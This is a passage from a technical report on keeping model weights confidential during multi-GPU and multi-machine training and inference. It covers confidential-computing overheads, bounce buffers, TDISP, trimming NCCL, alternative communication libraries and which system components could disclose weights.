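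The speed tests are well designed. Each pair of runs used the same server, disks and GPUs, and differed only in the GPU's confidential mode and whether the VM was confidential. Asad and Grunseid also restarted the system before each run, because leftover state distorted the results. One early run without a restart showed a 16% overhead for a workload whose real overhead was 2%.

| Test on B200 GPUs | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Change |
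| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCCL all-reduce, four GPUs | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% less bandwidth |
| NCCL all-to-all, four GPUs | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% less bandwidth |
| Small write from one GPU to another | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | About 4 times slower |
| Training a dense model with 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% slower |
| Training the same model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% slower |
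| Training a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% slower |

The changes in the first two rows are calculated from the speeds printed in the study, which labels both as 10%. Its headline figure of 10 to 13% for training on eight GPUs excludes the 8-bit run.

These training jobs used tensor and expert parallelism, which send activations over NVLink while the weights stay on their GPUs. A job that uses FSDP also sends weights and gradients, so its slowdown could differ.

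The throughput lost to confidential computing depended mostly on the software and the length of the answers. A mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight when the answers were long, but 14% on eight GPUs when they were only 256 tokens. On a single GPU, the unmodified SGLang inference engine lost 34 to 39%, because the GPU waited while each step's output was copied to the host. In a test with a different model, a patched version lost less than 1%.

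The earlier *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a far larger slowdown. It found that encrypting the traffic between four GPUs made each training step 8.68 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for the language model GPT-2-XL. At each step of a ring all-reduce, every GPU decrypts and checks the data it receives, then encrypts the data it passes on. PyTorch also splits the gradients into many small all-reduces, each of which adds a fixed overhead.

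Batching the gradients into larger transfers reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times. The setting that controls this is `bucket_cap_mb`.

NVIDIA has never shipped an H100 mode that encrypts NVLink, so these results don't describe a product an operator could have used. They are also a poor guide to Blackwell's performance, since Blackwell has dedicated hardware for NVLink encryption. The effect of message size probably does apply to Blackwell, because small writes also lost the most performance on the B200.

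### Between machines: the slow path

NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid confirm that it is blocked on the B200, so data must go through the CPUs on both machines. The steps below are inferred from how bounce buffers and confidential VMs work:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the weights and writes them to a bounce buffer.
2. A CPU core in the VM decrypts them into the VM's private memory.
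3. The CPU encrypts them again, with a key that the receiving VM also has, and puts the result in a second shared buffer.
4. The NIC sends the ciphertext to the other machine.
5. The receiving CPU decrypts the weights, encrypts them for its own GPU and writes them to a bounce buffer.
6. The receiving GPU decrypts them into protected memory.

The third step isn't automatic and is easy to miss. A confidential VM treats the NIC as untrusted, so the NIC can reach only shared memory, which the operator can also read. NCCL doesn't encrypt its network traffic. A job that only turns on confidential computing could therefore expose plaintext weights to the operator.

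The weights have to be encrypted inside the VM, because if the NIC encrypted them, they would already be in shared memory as plaintext when the NIC read them. One option is to run NCCL over TCP and have the VM's kernel encrypt the traffic with IPsec.

#### The 70-billion example, with bounce buffers

In the earlier example, each machine sent 137.8 GB during one pass through the layers. The table shows how long that would take at different speeds. These times are calculated, not measured, and Asad and Grunseid didn't test transfers between machines.

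| Path | Speed per machine | Time for 137.8 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUDirect RDMA through eight 400 Gb/s ports | 400 GB/s | 0.34 s |
| Bounce buffers at 10 GB/s per GPU | 80 GB/s | 1.7 s |
| The same, if sending and receiving share one CPU core per GPU | 40 GB/s | 3.4 s |
| Bounce buffers at 3.5 GB/s per GPU | 28 GB/s | 4.9 s |

The 1.7 seconds is a lower bound because it excludes network encryption. At the study's maximum of 13.9 GB/s per core, one pass over 137.8 GB takes one core about 10 seconds. Unlike the encryption for the GPU, this work can be spread over many cores.

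A full training step, with two all-gathers and a reduce-scatter, sends 413 GB and would need at least 5.2 seconds of communication instead of 1.0.

#### Keep the weights inside one machine

The simplest way to avoid the slow path is to send fewer weights over it. In the example, a sharding group inside one machine needed about 105 GB per GPU. Asad and Grunseid put the usable memory of a B200 at 183 GB. A group of eight would fit if the activations and everything else need less than 78 GB per GPU, and its all-gathers would use encrypted NVLink.

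The machines would still have to combine their gradients. A ring all-reduce between eight machines sends 2 × 7/8 × 140 = 245 GB per machine in each step, which takes 3.1 seconds at 80 GB/s. This saves about 40% of the communication time, but the gradients may still need encryption.

Inference suits this approach better. Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. The weights would cross the slow path only when the machine loads them.

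### Encrypt the weights on the GPU

A program could also encrypt its shard on the GPU before calling NCCL and decrypt the other shards after they arrive. This works for all-gathers and broadcasts but not for gradients, which the GPUs have to add along the way. In the example, each GPU would encrypt its own 2.19 GB once and decrypt the 137.8 GB it receives. The GPUs in the middle of a ring could pass the ciphertext on without decrypting it first.

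The proxy thread, the NIC, the switches and the cables would then carry only ciphertext. We found no published system or measurement of this for NCCL, so an operator would have to build and test it. Mishandling keys or counters can completely break the security of AES-GCM.

Someone with root on the host could still take the keys or read the GPU's memory without confidential computing. Turning it on would send the ciphertext through the bounce buffers and encrypt it a second time, so the speed limit would remain.

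The GPU might in principle get around that limit by writing ciphertext to the unprotected part of its memory, where the NIC could fetch it, since other devices can reach that part. NVIDIA's software doesn't support this, because it doesn't allow any GPUDirect RDMA in confidential mode.

### TDISP: let the NIC in

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for admitting PCIe devices to a confidential VM. "TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the general name for such a protected area. The process has four steps:

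1. The device proves its identity and reports measurements of its firmware.
2. The device and the CPU's trusted security code agree on keys, and hardware encrypts the PCIe link between them.
3. The VM checks the evidence and accepts or rejects the device.
4. An accepted device can read and write the VM's private memory directly, while the IOMMU limits it to the memory assigned to it.

Asad and Grunseid point out that GPUDirect RDMA could work inside the protected area if the GPU and the NIC were both admitted to it. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the CPU and the GPU must both support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. The same should apply to a switch between the GPU and the NIC.

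Admitting the NIC to the trust boundary makes its firmware part of the trusted code. Attestation can detect rewritten firmware, but it would pass a NIC running genuine firmware with an undiscovered flaw, and the card flaws of July 2026 were of that kind. TDISP protects data only as far as the NIC, so the network still needs encryption such as PSP or IPsec. NIC-based encryption would then protect the weights from the operator, because they would no longer sit in shared memory before reaching the NIC.

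| Part | What public sources confirm |
| --- | --- |
| Intel CPUs | Intel has published a design, TDX Connect |
| AMD CPUs | AMD has published a design, SEV-TIO |
| Linux | Version 6.19 (February 2026) has initial support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication, with more planned |
| Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Driver 590 still used bounce buffers, and so did the B200 study with driver 595 |
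| NICs | No product confirmed |

The Linux and driver 590 entries come from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. As of early October 2026, I found no public source confirming a shipping platform that admits both a GPU and a NIC through TDISP. Super Protocol (2026), a vendor of confidential AI services, still lists NVIDIA's 72-GPU systems as "expected", but its page is weak evidence because it is dated in the future.

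Operators should therefore plan for bounce buffers. A vendor that claims TDISP support should name the exact CPU, GPU, NIC, PCIe switch, kernel and driver. The operator can then run a GPUDirect RDMA transfer in confidential mode and ask for attestation evidence from both the GPU and the NIC. If the transfer works without evidence from the NIC, that suggests part of the protection is off.

### What independent analysis found

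NVIDIA hasn't published detailed specifications of its GPU confidential computing design. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of it for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, partly by observing data that passed through shared memory. They tested a single H100 in a VM protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, with drivers 550 and 570, and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

| Path between the VM and the GPU | Finding |
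| --- | --- |
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | Contents encrypted, but queue positions and addresses in plaintext, so the host might repeat, reorder or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Timing reveals the size of larger transfers |
| Reports of memory faults | A counter is visible to the host, with little risk |
| Unified memory, which CPU and GPU programs share | Some queue data unprotected, though signatures should stop altered commands |
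| Commands that erase GPU memory | Signed but readable, and the signal that the work is done can be forged |
| CUDA transfers, including weights | Unknown, because the software is closed |

None of the tests recovered weights, but the researchers couldn't check the path that carries them and could only infer that CUDA encrypts bulk data as described above. The study is therefore good evidence that NVIDIA protected most of the control traffic and overlooked some details, but weak evidence about whether the weights are protected.

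The researchers also scanned the 16 MB window that holds the GPU's control registers, as an attacker on the host might. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned nonzero values. NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of those locations do.

The VM is the other weak point because it holds plaintext weights and fully controls the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into it doesn't need to defeat the GPU's protections. Researchers have found a series of flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, and fixing them requires firmware updates. A compromised process in the training job has the same access as it would without confidential computing, because it already runs inside the VM.

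#### GPU memory isn't encrypted

According to Jain and colleagues, NVIDIA controls access to the B200's memory but leaves the contents in plaintext, because encrypting every access would be too slow. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also describes data in the H100's memory as plaintext while the GPU works on it. Asad and Grunseid describe weights as encrypted in GPU memory, which contradicts Jain and colleagues' account of the B200.

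An attacker would have to get past the firewalls through a firmware flaw or probe the memory physically. These GPUs' memory is inside the chip package, which is difficult to open without destroying the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips are outside the package, does encrypt the traffic to them.

Jain and colleagues' defence, CloakLM, shuffles the weights in GPU memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They present it as a way to make attacks harder, not to keep the weights secret. It doesn't help against someone who can read the map from shuffled to real positions.

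### Check the application and every machine

Attestation of the VM and the GPU doesn't show which program is using them. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) points out that an administrator of Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers, can open a root shell inside a confidential VM with one ordinary command.

In EnclaveX, a kernel module inside the VM measures the running application and sends a signed result to a separate attestation service. The service releases decryption keys only if the VM, the GPU and the application all match the owner's policy. The VM's kernel also blocks memory dumps. An administrator with a shell therefore shouldn't be able to get the key to an encrypted model file, although this protection depends on the kernel that the administrator and the job share.

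Schambach and colleagues tested the system on one H200 with Intel TDX, serving a model with 8 billion weights. The application check added no measurable overhead. The confidential VM reduced throughput by 35 to 63% compared with an ordinary VM, and the loss was smallest with large batches. Some of this loss may come from the inference software, as it did in the B200 study. They didn't test the system across multiple GPUs or machines. Some of them work for Scontain, whose SCONE software EnclaveX uses.

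Every machine in a cluster needs to pass attestation. Jain and colleagues note that a single machine outside the protected environment breaks the chain of protection. NCCL's start-up exchange doesn't require attestation, so another component has to enforce it. For example, the attestation service can hold the network encryption keys and release them only to machines that pass.

To test this, the operator can start one machine with an altered software image and let it try to join a job that uses dummy weights. The attestation service should refuse to give that machine the network key, and NCCL on the other machines should fail to connect to it. The operator should then repeat the test with the approved image and check that the job starts.

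## Reduce the code and hardware that must be trusted

Attestation can confirm that a machine runs approved software, but approved software can still have flaws. An operator can lower this risk by running less code or by preventing some of it from accessing plaintext weights. Most recent work on GPU communication aims for speed instead and usually adds code.

### Leave out what the job doesn't use

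NCCL supports many kinds of hardware, but any one job uses only some of them. An operator can turn off much of the unused support. Setting names can change between releases, so the operator needs to check them against the reference for the running version.

| What to leave out | How | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network, tuner and profiler plugins | Set each plugin's variable to `none` | Possibly slower collectives, and not an option where the network needs a plugin, as on AWS |
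| Fallback to TCP | `NCCL_NET=IB` | The job stops if InfiniBand or RoCE fails |
| In-network reduction between machines | Keep `NCCL_COLLNET_ENABLE` at 0 | Nearly twice the gradient traffic in a large all-reduce |
| Addition inside NVLink switches | `NCCL_NVLS_ENABLE=0` | Slower all-reduces within a machine |
| NCCL's monitoring service | `NCCL_RAS_ENABLE=0` | Less help in diagnosing a stuck job |
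| GPU code for other GPU generations | Build NCCL with `NVCC_GENCODE` set to one generation | The operator maintains its own build |

The measures in the first five rows stop code from running but leave it in the library, where a compromised process can turn it back on. They help against flaws that an outsider could reach and against a hostile file that NCCL would otherwise load as a plugin. They don't help if the NCCL build is malicious.

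According to NVIDIA, the build option in the last row also makes the binary smaller. An operator could go further and delete source files, but would have to repeat the deletion and testing for every release.

Removing unused communication groups also reduces the NIC's access to plaintext. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) explains that NCCL allocates buffers and queue pairs for each group, partner and protocol. In early experiments for Llama 4 at Meta, NCCL used about 10 GB of GPU memory across more than ten groups. Part of that memory is staging buffers, through which the NIC can access plaintext.

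### Use a smaller library

MSCCL++, an open-source communication library from Microsoft, has three layers (Hwang, Jangda and colleagues, 2025). The lowest provides basic operations, such as writing to another GPU's memory. The middle layer is a small language for writing collective algorithms, and the top layer is a replacement for NCCL's functions. A program that needs only an all-gather could use the lowest layer and skip the rest.

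When MSCCL++ runs over InfiniBand, the GPU puts a request in a queue, and a CPU thread reads it and posts an RDMA write. The data goes from the source buffer to the destination without staging buffers. The thread then raises a counter in the receiving GPU's memory with a remote atomic operation. MSCCL++ therefore still needs a CPU thread and a verbs library, and the receiver must permit atomic operations as well as writes.

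Hwang and colleagues count only the lines changed to support AMD's MI300X GPU, which were 35,480 in RCCL and 1,307 in MSCCL++, and don't give the total size of either library. These counts are good evidence that MSCCL++ adapts to new hardware with less code, but they don't show how much code must be trusted to run a job. To measure that, an operator would have to count both libraries in the way described earlier.

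The speed results are clearer. The baseline was NCCL 2.26.2, with its settings tuned for each test.

| Test | MSCCL++ compared with the baseline |
| --- | --- |
| All-gather of 1 MB or more, A100 GPUs | Up to 1.8 times as fast |
| All-reduce of 1 MB or more, eight H100 GPUs | Up to 2.4 times as fast |
| Generating text with Llama 3 70B in vLLM, eight A100 GPUs | 1.11 times as fast on average |
| Generating text with DeepSeek-V3 in SGLang, 16 H100 GPUs | 1.31 times as fast on average |

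These are the developers' own measurements, and they didn't test training. Still, a smaller library doesn't have to be slower.

Two things could cancel the reduction in trusted code. RCCL has adopted MSCCL++ as its default for current and future AMD hardware, so on those clusters MSCCL++ comes as part of the larger library. MSCCL++ can also run collectives from an execution plan, a list of operations that an interpreter on the GPU carries out. A tampered plan could send data to the wrong GPU in the job, so an operator should protect plan files as carefully as code.

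### Move the proxy thread into its own process

NCCL's proxy thread runs inside the training process, so a flaw in it could expose everything the process holds. A separate process could do the same work with access to the RDMA device, the registered buffers and a block of shared memory for requests, but not to the model files, the Python packages or the front-end network. DMA-BUF already lets one process register another's GPU memory.

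The interface between the two processes could be small. *UCCL-Tran* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network plugin for NCCL and RCCL that passes requests to its transport threads through shared memory. It does this with eight calls, which cover connections, memory registration, sending and receiving. The paper doesn't describe giving these threads fewer rights, so the design shows only that a narrow interface can be fast enough.

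The split would help in two ways:

- The operator could give the RDMA device files only to the transfer process, which would refuse any partner outside the job. A compromised Python package in the training process could then no longer open its own RDMA connection. It could still try TCP, where firewalls and logs work.
- A flaw in the transfer process would expose only the shared buffers, though all the weights still pass through them in turn.

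The transfer process would still have to be trusted, because it tells the NIC what to send and where. NCCL normally runs the proxy as a thread, so an operator would have to change the code and maintain the change. To test the split, the operator can try to open a `uverbs` file from the training account while the job is running, which should fail.

### Let the GPU drive the network card

GPU-initiated networking takes the CPU thread out of each transfer, though CPU code still sets up the connections. The benefit depends on message size. Si and colleagues model the time for one GPU to send a message to every other GPU as

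T = Tc × (N − 1) + S / BW

Here Tc is the CPU time needed to prepare one message, N is the number of GPUs, S is the size of each message and BW is the bandwidth. If Tc is 1 microsecond, N is 64 and BW is 50 GB/s, preparing the messages takes 63 microseconds. Sending 128 KB takes only 2.6 microseconds, so the CPU is the bottleneck. Sending a 2.19 GB shard from the 70-billion-weight example takes 44 milliseconds, so the CPU accounts for about 0.1% of the time.

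Weight transfers therefore gain almost nothing from GPU-initiated networking. GPU-initiated networking is meant for small messages, such as the activations in mixture-of-experts models, and the gain isn't certain even for those. Hwang and colleagues replaced GPU-initiated transfers with their CPU thread in DeepEP, DeepSeek's library for this traffic, and saw no noticeable difference on 16 H100 GPUs. But Zhou and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of a 10% loss when a CPU thread passes on the GPU's requests.

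The proxy thread can no longer misdirect individual transfers, but GPU code now controls the NIC's queues. A process runs GPU code from many libraries, and a memory error in any of it might corrupt a request or create a new one.

NVIDIA's NVSHMEM library offers GPU-initiated transfers and requires every GPU to allocate and register a memory region of the same size. An operator can reduce exposure by keeping weights out of that region and using GPU-initiated networking only for the traffic that needs it.

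### Recent designs mostly add code

#### UCCL-Tran moves work from the NIC to the CPU

A NIC normally decides how fast to send data, which network path to use and when to resend lost packets. UCCL-Tran makes these decisions in software on the CPU for every 32 KB of data, while the NIC still moves the data directly between GPUs. Zhou and colleagues wrote it in 28,400 lines of C++. It uses two extra CPU cores per NIC, or 16 in a server with eight NICs. Using it on AWS's NICs also requires changing about 170 lines of NCCL, including GPU code.

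It was up to 4.5 times as fast as the standard path on NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 cards and sped up one training job on AMD GPUs by up to 7.5%.

How much leaves the NIC depends on the type of connection:

| Connection | NICs | What the NIC still does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable connection (UC) | NVIDIA | Cuts data into packets and reassembles it |
| Reliable connection (RC), with congestion control off | Broadcom, and NVIDIA if the operator prefers it | The same, and also resends lost packets |
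| Unreliable datagram (UD) | AWS | Sends and receives single packets |

Running the transport in software reduces dependence on closed firmware for speed and reliability, but not for confidentiality, because the NIC still reads the plaintext. A software transport can also make it easier to use cards from several makers, because the cards no longer have to handle details such as congestion control the same way.

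UCCL-Tran also changes which network attacks are possible. UC connections don't support remote reads, so an attacker couldn't use one to read weights out of memory. But UC is designed to tolerate lost packets, so a receiver generally accepts the start of a new message whatever its sequence number. An attacker forging packets therefore doesn't have to guess that number, although a forged write still needs a valid rkey.

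UCCL-Tran also spreads each transfer over up to 256 paths. A compromised switch in the middle of the network would receive only part of the data, but the switch next to the server would still receive all of it.

Because the CPU handles every piece of a transfer, UCCL-Tran could also log what each job sends, which ordinary RDMA doesn't allow. Zhou and colleagues suggest logging congestion and lost packets. UCCL-Tran could log the partner and size of each transfer in the same way, but a compromised process could falsify that log.

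#### NCCLX runs beside NCCL

NCCLX, Meta's version of NCCL, adds a transport layer called CTran. CTran gives each communication group a CPU thread that runs the communication algorithm and posts RDMA writes straight from the application's buffers, whereas NCCL leaves most of the algorithm to GPU code. During transfers that use only the network, the GPU just waits.

Si and colleagues report that NCCLX shortened Llama 4 training steps by up to 12% and made start-up as much as 11 times faster on 96,000 GPUs. But NCCLX increases the amount of code that must be trusted. It keeps the original NCCL and sends each operation either to NCCL or to its own code, so a reviewer has to read both.

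CTran removes the staging buffers from its own path but registers more of the application's memory. In one mode, it registers a buffer when a collective first uses it and keeps the registration. In another, it registers a large pool in advance. Short-lived registrations would expose less, but registering memory is slow. Si and colleagues measured hundreds of microseconds to a few milliseconds per buffer, with occasional spikes of 100 milliseconds. Registering 80 layers one at a time, at 1 millisecond each, would add 0.08 seconds to the 0.34-second pass in the 70-billion-parameter example.

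For one kind of operation, every member of a group also gets the address and key of every other member's buffer and can write to that buffer at any time. The operator should therefore group only machines with the same trust level.

NCCLX processes find each other at start-up through PyTorch's TCPStore, so the earlier advice about isolating the start-up network applies too. A separate coordinator, which tells groups of GPUs when to leave or rejoin a running job, also needs protection. An attacker who controlled it might be able to let a machine join the exchange of gradients.

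#### What each design adds and removes

| Design | Adds | Removes from the data path | Dependence on closed firmware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSCCL++ | A second library, unless it replaces NCCL completely | Staging buffers | Unchanged |
| GPU-initiated networking | Network code on the GPU | The proxy thread, in the direct version | Unchanged |
| UCCL-Tran | 28,400 lines of C++ | Congestion control in the NIC, and loss recovery on some cards | Lower for speed and reliability, unchanged for confidentiality |
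| NCCLX | CTran, in addition to NCCL | Staging buffers and most of the GPU code in network-only transfers | Unchanged for confidentiality |

The amount of code that can access the weights will probably keep growing. PyTorch designed torchcomms so that researchers and hardware vendors can add their own communication stacks, and code that a training process loads this way can usually access the weights.

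### What formal verification can prove

A formal proof shows that a mathematical model of a system always has some property, but it doesn't cover anything outside the model. Three kinds of proof are relevant to this path.

Proofs about collective algorithms can show that every block of data reaches the right GPUs. For instance, *Synthesizing Optimal Collective Algorithms* uses an automated solver to find schedules that meet this requirement. In an all-gather, every GPU must end up with all the blocks. A schedule that meets the requirement could still expose the blocks to others, because the solver doesn't model the network, the keys or the code that carries out the schedule.

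Formal models of RDMA's memory behaviour describe the order in which writes become visible. A developer could use a good model to prove that a receiver never uses a buffer too early, the error that NCCL's dummy read guards against. The proof would assume that the NIC follows the model, so it wouldn't cover malicious or faulty firmware. It also wouldn't necessarily cover the GPU, which can reorder its own writes. Hwang and colleagues dealt with this by having a single instruction write both the data and its "ready" flag.

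Verified kernels and drivers come closest to protecting confidentiality. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of C with a machine-checked proof. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware works correctly and that devices with direct memory access either are trustworthy or can't reach protected memory. NICs and GPUs both have direct memory access. NVIDIA's open GPU driver has roughly 100 times as much code as seL4 and also depends on closed firmware.

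Hwang et al. and Zhou et al. test the performance of their systems but do not formally verify them. Research on verification moves quickly, so an operator should look for newer results before ruling it out. The most realistic parts to verify are small ones, such as the interface to a separate transfer process or the code that checks its list of partners.

### Compare three stacks

The table compares three ways to all-gather weights over InfiniBand in the 64-GPU example. It lists a component as able to copy weights if a fault or malicious change in it could disclose them, and it assumes no confidential computing.

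- The default stack is NCCL as installed, with whatever plugins it finds.
- The trimmed stack uses the settings from the start of this section.
- In the encrypted stack, the training process encrypts its shard on the GPU. It shares only buffers of encrypted data with a second process, which runs the trimmed NCCL.

| Part | Default | Trimmed | Encrypted on the GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training program, PyTorch and other packages | Can copy weights | Can copy weights | Can copy weights |
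| GPU, its firmware and CUDA | Can copy weights | Can copy weights | Can copy weights |
| Linux kernel, with its GPU and RDMA drivers | Can copy weights | Can copy weights | Can copy weights |
| NCCL, including the proxy thread | Can copy weights | Can copy weights | Can only disrupt |
| Verbs library | Can copy weights | Can copy weights | Can only disrupt |
| Plugins | Can copy weights | Not loaded | Not loaded |
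| Network card and its firmware | Can copy weights | Can copy weights | Can only disrupt |
| Switches and cables | Can copy weights | Can copy weights | Can only disrupt |
| Network management | Can help others copy weights | Can help others copy weights | Can only disrupt |
| Encryption code and key service | Not used | Not used | Can copy weights |
| **Parts that could disclose weights** | **9** | **8** | **4** |

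Trimming removes only one part from the list, though it also reduces the amount of NCCL code that runs. Encrypting on the GPU takes five more parts off and adds one. These results follow from the design and haven't been tested, and they hold only under certain conditions:

- NCCL has to run in a separate process. If it stays in the training process, it can read the plaintext before the GPU encrypts it.
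- The IOMMU has to confine the NIC to the encrypted buffers, and traffic between devices has to pass through it. On a machine that follows the usual bare-metal advice, a malicious NIC could take over the host and read the plaintext from there.
- The authentication tag has to cover the sender, the training step and the position in the model. Otherwise, a switch or NIC could replay an old shard or swap two shards without the receiver noticing.

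Parts that can only disrupt the job can do so by dropping, delaying or corrupting data. The authentication tags make the receiver reject corrupted weights, so an attack would stop or slow the job instead of changing the model. These parts could also see the size and timing of every transfer.

The biggest limitation is that the encrypted stack doesn't work for gradients, which have to be added together. A training job would need a second, ordinary NCCL connection for its reduce-scatters, and if that ran in the training process, NCCL would have to be trusted again. The encrypted stack therefore suits transfers that involve no addition, such as reinforcement-learning updates and weight copies to new inference machines.
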